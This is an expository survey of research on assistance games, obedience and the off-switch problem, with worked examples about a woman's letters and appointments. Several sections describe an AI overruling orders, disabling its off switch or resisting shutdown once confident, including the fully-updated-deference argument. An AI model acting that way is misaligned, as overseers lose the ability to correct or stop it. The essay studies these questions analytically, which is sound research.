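*AssistanceZero* dealt with the problem of too many goals, but without using language. A person builds a house from blocks in the computer game Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

A standard learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points. One attempted fix rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting and acting instead. AssistanceZero keeps the shared reward. It learns to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, then plans by simulating what might follow. In a test with a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions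 from 200 to 158.

The simulated person had to resemble a real one, but simulated builders that simply maximized reward did not, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and they predicted people's individual actions poorly. A model that combined planning with imitation of five recorded players did much better. If an assistant relies on the Boltzmann rule, this is a reason to check the rule against the person it serves.

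Real players then built the same house with different assistants and rated their helpfulness out of five. AssistanceZero got 3.1, an assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert got 1.7, and the expert himself got 4.0. Players particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

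The researchers also outlined how to train a chatbot in this way. Its messages and the user's would be the moves of the game. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed it. The reward would depend on the whole conversation, so the chatbot would have a reason to ask questions early. They proposed this as future work and didn't test it.

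### Goals that nobody wrote down

In each of these experiments, someone had specified the goal before the assistant started: a gem, a set of eight weights, a book or a blueprint. The researchers could therefore compare the assistant's guess with the actual goal afterwards. The people giving instructions, real or simulated, also wanted the assistant to succeed and knew exactly what success was.

The woman with the letters has no blueprint. She may not have decided how much she cares about a friend she hasn't written to since spring, and a bad week may have influenced her instruction. Asking her to grade the assistant at the end of the year would help, but she could grade only what she knew about, so she might give it full marks even if it had let a friendship lapse without telling her.

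## When an assistant that reads orders as evidence obeys them

CLIPS brought two red keys to a principal who had asked for one, departing from her words to get her what she wanted. An assistant that works this way will eventually receive an order it thinks is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when such an assistant carries out the order anyway, and whether the person is better off when it doesn't.

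### What obedience costs

Their model resembles an assistance game. In each round, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot chooses which action to take. It learns about her reward from her orders, which are not always the best ones for her. The reward of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as the hour, price and distance of a dentist appointment. The robot's action in one round doesn't affect the options in the next.

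A *blindly obedient* robot does whatever she orders. The alternative is a robot that uses all her orders so far to estimate the weights, then takes the action that is best under its estimate. Milli and colleagues compare the two with a pair of measures:

- *Obedience* is the probability that the robot does what she has just ordered.
- The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with following the order.

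A robot that follows every order gets exactly the reward that the human's orders produce, so its advantage over pure obedience is zero. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

The best possible robot picks the action with the highest expected reward, given its updated beliefs about the weights. If its model of the human is correct, it never does worse on average than a blindly obedient robot, because the action she ordered is always one of its options and it deviates only when another has higher expected reward.

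This robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose she never makes a mistake. Then her orders rule out all weights except those under which each order was the best action. The latest order is best under every remaining possibility, and so best on average, so the robot obeys it. Now suppose the robot obeys every order, which makes its advantage zero throughout. As long as it gave the true weights some probability at the start, it eventually learns them and earns as much as anyone could. Since its advantage is still zero, her orders must earn that much too, so she never makes a mistake.

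When a person sometimes gives wrong orders, the assistant obeys less as it learns what they want, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one. Suppose a woman tells her assistant each week whether to keep or bin a newspaper supplement. Her preference is fixed, and her orders match it 90% of the time. The assistant starts with no idea what she prefers, so it follows the first order. If she says "bin it" in each of the first two weeks, the odds that she wants it binned are 81 to 1. If she says "keep it" in the third week, the odds fall only to 9 to 1, and the assistant still bins it. If she does want it binned, in the long run the assistant bins it every week and is always right while obeying nine orders in ten, whereas an assistant that obeyed every order would be right only nine weeks in ten.

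The more often a person gives poor orders, the more she can gain from an assistant that sometimes ignores them. But poor orders are also weaker evidence of what she wants, and in Milli and colleagues' simulations the advantage grew more slowly when the person was less reliable.

The supplement example also shows an assumption behind the theorem. If she said "keep it" in the third week because a friend had written the cover story, she made no mistake, and the assistant threw away something she wanted.

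### One surprising order

The following invented case has only two options. The assistant is 95% sure that the woman prefers morning appointments to afternoon ones, and she orders an afternoon appointment. If her orders match her preference 90% of the time, the probability that she prefers mornings is now

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68.

Her order changes the assistant's estimate a lot, but not enough, so it still books a morning. If her orders match her preference 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.16, and the assistant books the afternoon.

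Let p be the assistant's prior confidence that she wants something other than what she ordered, and r the reliability of her orders. If both mistakes are equally bad, the assistant obeys when r(1 − p) > p(1 − r), which simplifies to r > p. Raz's test of authority uses much the same comparison, but Raz wanted a directive to spare the subject this sort of calculation, whereas the assistant repeats it for every order.

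The threshold for overruling her depends on how bad each mistake is. In the 90% case, the odds are 0.095 to 0.045 in favour of mornings, so the assistant should book the afternoon if wrongly overruling her would be more than about 2.1 times as bad as wrongly obeying her. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the assistant will overrule even a woman who is right 99% of the time when it is already more than 99% confident in a different option.

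### The benefit of the doubt

Designers often replace full Bayesian updating with a method that takes less computation. One option is *maximum likelihood*, which ignores the prior and picks the weights under which her orders were most probable. In the appointment case, a maximum-likelihood assistant compares 0.90 with 0.10 and books the afternoon, regardless of its earlier confidence in mornings.

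Milli and colleagues prove that no robot that infers reward from orders is more obedient to a first order than this one, which acts on the most likely weights. If any set of weights makes the order the best action, multiplying those weights by a large number makes it nearly certain that she would give that order. The most likely weights must explain the order at least as well, so under them she is more likely to give this order than all the others together, and it must also be the best action. The designer has to cap the size of the weights, because otherwise larger ones would always fit slightly better. The full Bayesian robot lacks this guarantee, since a strong enough prior can outweigh any single order.

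A robot that uses maximum likelihood also doesn't need to know how reliable she is. It can estimate only the product of the rationality parameter β and the weights from her orders, so a wrong β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the best action unchanged. A wrong assumption about her reliability can change the Bayesian robot's choice, which in the appointment case depended entirely on whether the designer had entered 90% or 99%.

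If the 95% confidence was justified and she is right 90% of the time, obeying her by booking the afternoon is a mistake in 68% of such cases. The extra obedience is also temporary. After two orders to bin the supplement and one to keep it, a maximum-likelihood assistant bins it too.

### Features the assistant doesn't know about

Every robot that infers weights will refuse some orders from the outset. Suppose the dentist offers nine o'clock, noon and three o'clock, and the assistant's model has only one feature, the hour. Its weight is positive if the assistant's user likes late appointments, which makes three o'clock best, and negative if she likes early ones, which makes nine o'clock best. She orders noon because it falls in her lunch break. Noon is not the single best time under any weight, so the assistant won't book it, however sure she is. Milli and colleagues call such an order *dominated*.

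Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error by removing features from a maximum-likelihood robot's model or adding irrelevant ones. In each round the robot chose among ten actions that differed in ten features, with the features and their weights drawn at random. The simulated person chose her orders by the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5 (they use the inverse, 2).

When the robot's model was missing features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. When the model had extra features, the robot was more obedient than one with the correct model, but in time it still reached the largest possible advantage. One likely reason it obeyed more is that each extra feature gives the robot another way to explain an order that would otherwise look like a mistake.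 Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features.

They also propose a test that a robot can run on itself. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that had been the only order it had ever received. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always pass, provided that dominated orders are rare. If it often fails, its model probably lacks something she cares about, so it keeps obeying her indefinitely. If it passes, it starts to use its own estimate. With a trial period of ten orders, the robot did better than it had without the test when features were missing, and no worse when they weren't. In the dentist example, the order for noon would count as a failure.

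Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

### Letting her decide

In this model, the assistant decides how to respond to an order it has already received. *The Off-Switch Game* is about an earlier decision, whether to give the person a chance to stop the assistant at all. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. Let U be the action's value to her, with switching off worth zero. If she never makes a mistake, waiting gives her the larger of U and zero, so it is at least as good as acting or switching off. If the assistant thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average than either.

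Russell's example is an assistant that is unsure whether to book a woman an expensive hotel, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) develops it further. In the first row of the table, the assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value between −40 and 60. In the second row, the range is −10 to 90.

| What the assistant believes the hotel is worth to her | Book at once | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs 2% of the time |
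| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 17.5 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 39.7 |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 39.2 |

A very unsure assistant gains a lot by asking the human. A fairly confident assistant gains half a point by asking if she never errs, but loses by asking if she errs 2% of the time. When the assistant is certain, asking can't help, and any chance that she errs is a reason not to ask.

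An assistant that reads orders as evidence is sometimes right not to obey them. *The Off-Switch Game* describes a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

The paper also gives a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is

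σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C),

where π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as lightning might cause it to. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when her decision depends more strongly on what the action is worth.

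A designer could make the robot more likely to leave its off switch working by making it more uncertain than the evidence justified, but in the paper's simulations this also made the robot less useful. Its usefulness fell more sharply when it had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the need to assume a normal distribution. They showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and how likely the human is to decide correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting at once when the losses she would prevent outweigh the gains she would prevent by mistake.

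In the second row of the table, the assistant is 90% confident that she wants the hotel. She loses 45 on average if it fails to book a hotel she wants, but only 5 if it books one she doesn't want. Neth calculates that asking stops being worthwhile once she errs more than about 1.2% of the time, compared with about 31% for the beliefs in the first row. If both mistakes were equally bad, the limit in the second row would be 10%.

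### Listening without deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem associated with the statistician I. J. Good, which says that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth points out that an assistant that defers must do what she decides, whereas one that only learns her answer can still choose for itself. In the second row of the table, where errors occur 2% of the time, an assistant that could listen without having to obey would listen, and then book the hotel whatever she said.

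Good's theorem also requires the assistant to maximize expected utility and to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers may prefer an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an assistant can have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so an assistant that understood its own limits couldn't be certain of doing it.

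Milli and colleagues argue that an assistant shouldn't defer when it has good reason to think the human is mistaken, and Neth accepts this when the assistant's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch argument was attractive because, if it held, designers who couldn't write down the correct reward function could rely on the assistant's uncertainty to keep it correctable. If deference depends on the prior, they need a good prior, which may be just as hard to write down. When the prior is confident enough, any human error rate above zero will stop the assistant from deferring.

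*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when a person and an assistant each see only part of the situation, the assistant can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, the assistant might know that the expensive hotel is the only one near the hospital where her mother is staying, while she sees only the price. Simple remedies, such as having the assistant communicate more, may backfire, according to the paper.

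Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a step in which the assistant learns what she wants. She first sends it messages about her preferences, such as which of two risottos she likes better. It estimates her tastes from these messages, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. They confirm the earlier result that if she sometimes errs, the assistant defers only if it is uncertain about her tastes, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

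Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never deferred, while three that tracked their uncertainty, exactly or approximately, sometimes did. They advise against using models that give no measure of uncertainty, and they cite neural networks as an example. The experiment supports tracking uncertainty more than it supports avoiding neural networks, because designers can build neural networks that estimate their uncertainty.

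A robot with a single estimate of the reward sees nothing to gain from asking a person what she wants. This is consistent with Milli and colleagues' praise for maximum likelihood, which also produces a single estimate, because their robot has already heard the order and gives it full weight. The same assistant could therefore be unusually obedient to the orders it receives while never prompting the person to give any.

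Asking also has a drawback in practice. Benavoli and colleagues find that if each message she sends the assistant is a burden to her, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who never errs. They conclude that a person who values the off switch shouldn't penalize messaging to the assistant. In the second row of the hotel table, asking gains at most half a point, so mild annoyance at being asked would outweigh the gain.

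### Confident and wrong

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement about whether weighing orders in this way is an advantage or a flaw in an assistant. Milli and colleagues argued that it is an advantage. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that it is a flaw, using a small game in which the assistant's program contains a mistake.

The assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person giving orders knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the assistant thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. An assistant with this error takes the risky action whatever she orders, because both values are greater than 1. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which takes 2.5 off her average. The other 95% add at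 most 1.9, so her average is negative.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to shut down, because the same mistake leads it to conclude that shutting down would be worse. But if the designers hard-code it to stop when told, she can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the assistant disobeys. She gets 1 when the program is correct and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.9.

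Carey explains that Milli and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes the assistant's updated beliefs are correct. Their test for missing features can also fail. Suppose the woman always has her old letters archived, but the assistant's software records "archive" and "delete" as one action, "clear". During the trial period, the assistant predicts every order perfectly. Then it starts to act on its own estimate and deletes the letters.

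Carey's game shows that such failures are possible but not how often they would happen, and its numbers assign an extremely large loss to one programming error. But an off switch is needed mainly when something else has gone wrong. If it works only when the prior and the reward model are right, it protects the human least in those cases.

### When there is nothing left to learn

A related objection applies even without a programming error. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response to Russell's research centre at Berkeley, CHAI, from MIRI, the organization of the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument runs roughly as follows:

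1. An uncertain assistant defers because the person knows something about its goal that it doesn't.
2. It can often learn the same thing by watching her, without letting her switch it off.
3. Once it has learned all it can, her protests add nothing, because it has already allowed for them. It averages over whatever uncertainty remains and pursues the result as a fixed goal.
4. If none of the reward functions it considered was the right one, that goal is wrong, and the assistant will defend it as firmly as if the designers had written it in from the start.
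5. A capable assistant can foresee this, so it may have a reason to resist being switched off now, while it is still uncertain.

*The Off-Switch Game* concedes part of the second step. In its model, the robot can learn only from her decision, but the paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide. Suppose the assistant in the first row of the hotel table could learn her exact preference from her diary. If she errs 5% of the time, asking her is worth 16.7 and reading the diary without asking is worth 18.

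Defenders of assistance games reply that refusing to defer is harmless, or even desirable, if the assistant has the right model and has learned what the human wants. On this view the objection is about misspecification, because the fourth step works only if the assistant's list omits the true reward function or the assistant misreads the evidence. They add that an assistant with much at stake would spend a long time learning before it did anything drastic, and that designers could leave it permanently uncertain to some degree.

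The reply seems right about where the error comes from, but it is less reassuring about whether the error can be corrected. An assistant that considers only the hour of each appointment will never discover her lunch break, and more data can make it more confident in a wrong weight. Leaving it uncertain about that weight wouldn't help either, because the uncertainty has to cover the factor it has missed. The dispute is therefore about whether designers can write a broad enough set of possible reward functions and an accurate enough model of how people choose. If they can, the assistant's eventual confidence is justified; otherwise, she needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on convincing it.

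### Making instruction following the goal

Another proposal is to have the assistant aim to follow the principal's instructions as she means them, rather than to maximize its estimate of her reward. In Gabriel's terms, this is alignment with her instructions or expressed intentions. The assistant would still use evidence, but only to work out what she meant. If she clearly meant "afternoon", it would book the afternoon despite being 95% confident that she prefers mornings. That confidence would matter only if it suspected that "afternoon" was a slip of the tongue.

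An assistant that always obeys gives up the autonomy advantage, which is what it could gain by sometimes overruling the person giving the orders. It carries out her mistaken orders, but errors in its model of what she wants no longer lead it to overrule her. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often her orders are mistaken and how accurate the model is. Milli and colleagues' simulations, in which the model lacked some features that matter to her, suggest that relying on a poor model can easily be worse than following her mistaken orders.

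The reliability threshold still applies, because an assistant can also be confident and wrong about what someone meant. But people probably say what they mean more reliably than they order what is best for them. If she misspeaks 1% of the time and orders the wrong thing 10% of the time, an assistant that was 95% sure she would ask for a morning should still believe her when she says "afternoon". The assistant can also settle most doubts about her meaning by repeating the order back to her.

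Orders that she later cancels are harder. An assistant whose goal is to complete the instruction it already has would have a reason to stop her withdrawing it, just as Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. The goal has to be to follow whatever her current instructions are, without influencing which ones she gives. Carey's attempts to write a similar goal for shutdown show how easily this can go wrong. When the assistant could take a route that avoided the off switch, a large reward for shutting down made it shut down even when it was working properly. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down worked if avoiding the switch slightly reduced its reward, but failed if avoiding the switch slightly increased it.

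Carey would prefer to give the assistant a small separate module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. The module should be simple enough for programmers to verify, and the assistant should have no reason to remove it. The assistant could still treat other orders as evidence. But if the woman said "Stop answering my letters", it would stop, even if it was 95% sure that she was glad of the help.

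## What happens when the model of the speaker is wrong

Even if an assistant's model includes everything a woman cares about, the assistant can misread her if it is wrong about why she acts and speaks as she does. Suppose she answers her dentist's letter while the assistant watches, and leaves one from her cousin on the table. If she was showing the assistant how to handle her post, leaving that letter was part of the lesson, but if she was only getting through the post, she may have run out of time.

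Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching or teaching for ordinary behaviour. They distinguished four types:

- A *literal human* acts to get what she wants, as if nobody were learning from her.
- A *literal robot* infers her reward function on the assumption that she is a literal human.
- A *pedagogic human* chooses her actions to teach a literal robot what she wants.
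- A *pedagogic robot* infers her reward function on the assumption that she is a pedagogic human.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass, and a person shows it a route. If the grass is off limits, she takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

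Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability to 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67. A pedagogic robot raises it to 1, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. That certainty is unjustified if she wasn't teaching, but if she was, the literal robot is less confident than it should be.

### Which mistake is worse

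Write U(H, R) for the payoff that a human H and a robot R share, with H₀ and R₀ for the literal pair and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic pair. Milli and Dragan assume that each robot does as well as any robot could with the human it expects. They also assume that a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human would. The proof then takes three steps:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because no robot does better with a pedagogic human than the pedagogic robot.
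2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because teaching a literal robot doesn't make the result worse.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because no robot does better with a literal human than the literal robot.

In any game where both players have the same payoff, mistaking a teacher for a literal human is never worse than mistaking a literal human for a teacher.

Some invented rewards show the size of the difference. Say the robot gains 3 by crossing the grass if the grass is fine, loses 1 by crossing if it is off limits, and gets 0 on the pavement. After a demonstration on the pavement, the literal robot still crosses, because a one-third chance of gaining 3 outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing 1. The pedagogic robot stays off. Their average payoffs are:

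| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal robot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.50 |

With these rewards, the pedagogic robot does better on average once more than a third of people teach. So although the proof ranks the two mistakes, it doesn't show that designers should always build the literal robot.

### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested this on data from an experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people recruited online moved through coloured grids to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others were told that a learner would watch their route and then act in a different grid, and that they would earn the learner's points too. These teachers were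 more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. Each robot watched a route and guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions.

As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot guessed significantly less accurately with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But with the teachers, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. This conflicts with the first step of the proof, so the real teachers' behavior can't have fit the pedagogic robot's model of them.

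One reason is that some of the people who were meant to teach hardly did. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who weren't teaching, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were meant to be. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

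Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot's guesses by giving it a model of the teachers in which people mix teaching with ordinary behaviour from step to step. The guesses didn't improve, even though this model predicted the teachers' moves far better.

They also proved that a model can predict behaviour better and still give worse inferences. Their numerical example carries over to the letters. On nine mornings, the woman hands over a bundle of post:

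| What she wants | "Answer these" | "Deal with these" | "Sort these" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters answered (3 mornings) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Letters sorted (6 mornings) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose one assistant models her habits correctly, and another wrongly believes that when she wants sorting, she says "Deal with these" two-thirds of the time. Both consider the two wishes equally likely before she speaks. When she says "Deal with these", the accurate assistant gives sorting a probability of one-half, and the mistaken one gives it two-thirds. She wanted sorting on two of the three mornings she said it, so the mistaken assistant does better. The probabilities it gave to her actual wishes multiply to 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate assistant.

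The mistaken assistant does better only because its two errors offset each other. The speaker wanted sorting twice as often as answering, and neither assistant accounted for this. If the accurate assistant had, it would also have scored 0.148. So correcting one part of a model can make its inferences worse while another part is still wrong.

### The word "literal"

Milli and Dragan's literal robot watches someone walk and uses Bayes' rule to infer what she wants, as the pedagogic robot does. Both robots treat her actions as evidence about reward, and they differ only in what they assume about her purpose. The literal robot has no words to follow, so "literal" has a different sense here than in "literal reading" or "literal listener", and the result is not an argument for doing exactly what one is told.

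The result therefore doesn't by itself support treating instructions as commands, but it gives an assistant a reason not to read a message into everything the woman leaves undone or unsaid, because she may not have meant one.

An assistant can also infer how someone is speaking instead of assuming it, as Sumers and colleagues' listener did when it inferred how far ahead a guide was thinking. This helps only if the possibilities the assistant considers include the way the person actually speaks. The language models in *When Contextual Inference Fails* adjusted poorly to Literal Lisa.

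### Options she never considered

An assistant can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper packet, which contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

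The same can happen with instructions when an assistant is wrong about which options the speaker considered. Suppose the woman says "Answer these letters", not knowing that her assistant can also draft replies for her to check. If she doesn't care about checking them, finished replies are worth 3 to her and drafts 1. If she does care, these values are reversed. Leaving the letters alone is worth 0 either way. With β = 1 and even prior odds, an assistant that knows she considered only answering the letters or leaving them alone gives a 57% probability that she doesn't care about checking. An assistant that thinks she considered drafts and rejected them gives 88%, and is likely to post replies that she would have wanted to read first.

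Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in grids where the robot learned how bad lava was from a route a person showed it. They gave the robot a wrong list of the routes the person could have shown and measured how much worse it did than with the right list. A negative figure means the wrong list helped.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Could she choose the best route? | Average loss |
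| --- | --- | --- |
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some routes missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some routes missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

In every row the median loss was zero, because the robot often ended up with an equally good plan. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In one example of this kind, the person could choose only between two bad routes, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several better ones, but not the other bad one. Her route was the longest on the list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that she liked long routes and lava.

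Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list, which makes the last row less likely. That wouldn't have helped with the drafts, where the assistant's list was already too long. Their other suggestion, that the robot check its list with the person, works better there because the assistant can mention that it can write drafts. And if she chooses something that isn't on the list, the assistant can at least detect that the list is wrong and fall back on something safe.

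### Careless, short-sighted and mistaken choices

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that an observer who uses the Boltzmann rule with the wrong value for the rationality parameter β will still rank all possible policies correctly. The error only rescales the inferred rewards, as it did for the maximum-likelihood robot. The proof assumes unlimited observations and a single environment. It also assumes that the rule is otherwise right, since no other error in it is sure to leave the whole ranking intact. An observer who only needs to know which policies are best can tolerate more errors in the rule, as long as the person tries every action at least occasionally and chooses the best ones most often.

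An assistant lacks this protection if it has seen little of the woman or has to weigh her careful remarks against careless ones. Suppose she tells it at her desk to keep the catalogues, and later, distracted on the telephone, tells it to bin them. The right choice is worth one point more to her than the wrong one, and her β is 3 at her desk and 0.5 on the telephone. Each remark multiplies the odds of the choice it names by e to the power of β, so the two remarks together give odds of about 12 to 1 for keeping the catalogues. An assistant that uses β = 1 for both remarks gets even odds.

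The Boltzmann rule also treats mistakes as random slips, though many have a pattern. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that always assumed the Boltzmann rule with β = 10. Assuming the wrong rule hurt the robots' inferences far more than which irrationality the person had. In one case, the person planned at most four steps ahead, so she headed for a poor reward nearby and missed a better one further away. The robot concluded that the poor reward was nearly as good as the better one. Similarly, if the woman subscribes to a magazine because the first month is cheap, an assistant that assumes she considered the whole year's price will infer that she loves the magazine.

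She may also have the facts wrong. Suppose she tells the assistant to throw away an envelope from the tax office because she thinks it is a duplicate, but it contains a demand for payment. If the assistant knows this and assumes that she does too, it will infer that she doesn't mind penalties.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* illustrates the problem with a robot that has to reach some treasure quickly. A person wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, so she prefers a path that goes left. An observer who knows that the left side is a dead end, and assumes she knows it too, infers that she sees something valuable there. The paper's remedy is to score each short stretch of behaviour by

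Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T),

where r is her reward function, s_T is the state at the end of the stretch, and V is how well she expects things to go from there. Her false belief then shows up as a high V on the left, and r still says only that she wants the treasure.

The paper proves that the inferred r is correct even if her expectations are wrong, as long as she ranks the stretches by the futures she imagines will follow them. The proof also assumes she believes that no single stretch has a lasting effect. That is reasonable for throwing away a catalogue, but a cold reply may make a friend give up on her for good.

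### What behaviour cannot show

To allow for such errors, an assistant has to separate what the woman wants from how she goes about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do this from her behaviour alone, even if it knows exactly what she would do in every situation. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy, π:

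p(R) = π.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. If the woman always answers her sister's letters promptly, all of these explanations fit:

- She cares about her sister and acts sensibly.
- She wants nothing at all, and her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted.
- At every moment she wants only to do exactly what she does.
- She wants to lose touch with her sister, and always picks the action that serves her goals worst.

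When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that this preference doesn't help identify what the speaker wants. The explanations in which she wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what she does, are about as short as any, because they add very little to a description of her behaviour. The sensible explanation has to specify how strong each of her biases is, so it is probably longer, though they argue for this rather than prove it.

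Reversing both a person's tastes and how she acts on them hardly changes the length of a sensible explanation either. In the Boltzmann rule, exp(β · r) stays the same if β and r both change sign, so a woman who tends to choose what she likes behaves exactly like one with the opposite tastes who tends to choose what she dislikes. Skalse and Abate's reassurance about β therefore applies only when β is positive.

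Asking her doesn't fully solve the problem, because her answer is behaviour too. If she always acted against her own goals, she might say "I love my sister" because she doesn't love her. Nobody would believe this of a neighbour, and Armstrong and Mindermann think that's because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They think people can't have learned these *normative assumptions* from observation alone, and an assistant needs some too. One is that people mostly choose what they think is better for them. That rules out the possibility that she secretly wants to lose her sister, but it doesn't settle whether a late reply to a cousin comes from shame or indifference.

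### How much a small error matters

Designers therefore have to supply some of the model themselves, and they won't get it exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the model needs to be. They first proved that in tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to push a lever, a model can match a person's behaviour arbitrarily closely and still give a badly wrong reward function. But their proof relies on a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to record, which is unlikely in practice.

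Their more hopeful result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to reward. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. The technical condition is *strong log-concavity*, with a constant c that measures how strongly it holds. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) · average error in the model,

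where the error in the model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where the pad was. As the researchers made the observer's model more like the real players, its estimate steadily improved, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the estimate.

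Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and leave open how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because two reward functions can have similar parameters and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

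Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how each ranks policies. They prove that if an observer is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions change the world, the inferred reward function can be 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two rankings are almost unrelated. In their earlier paper, they had presumed that such small errors would do little harm.

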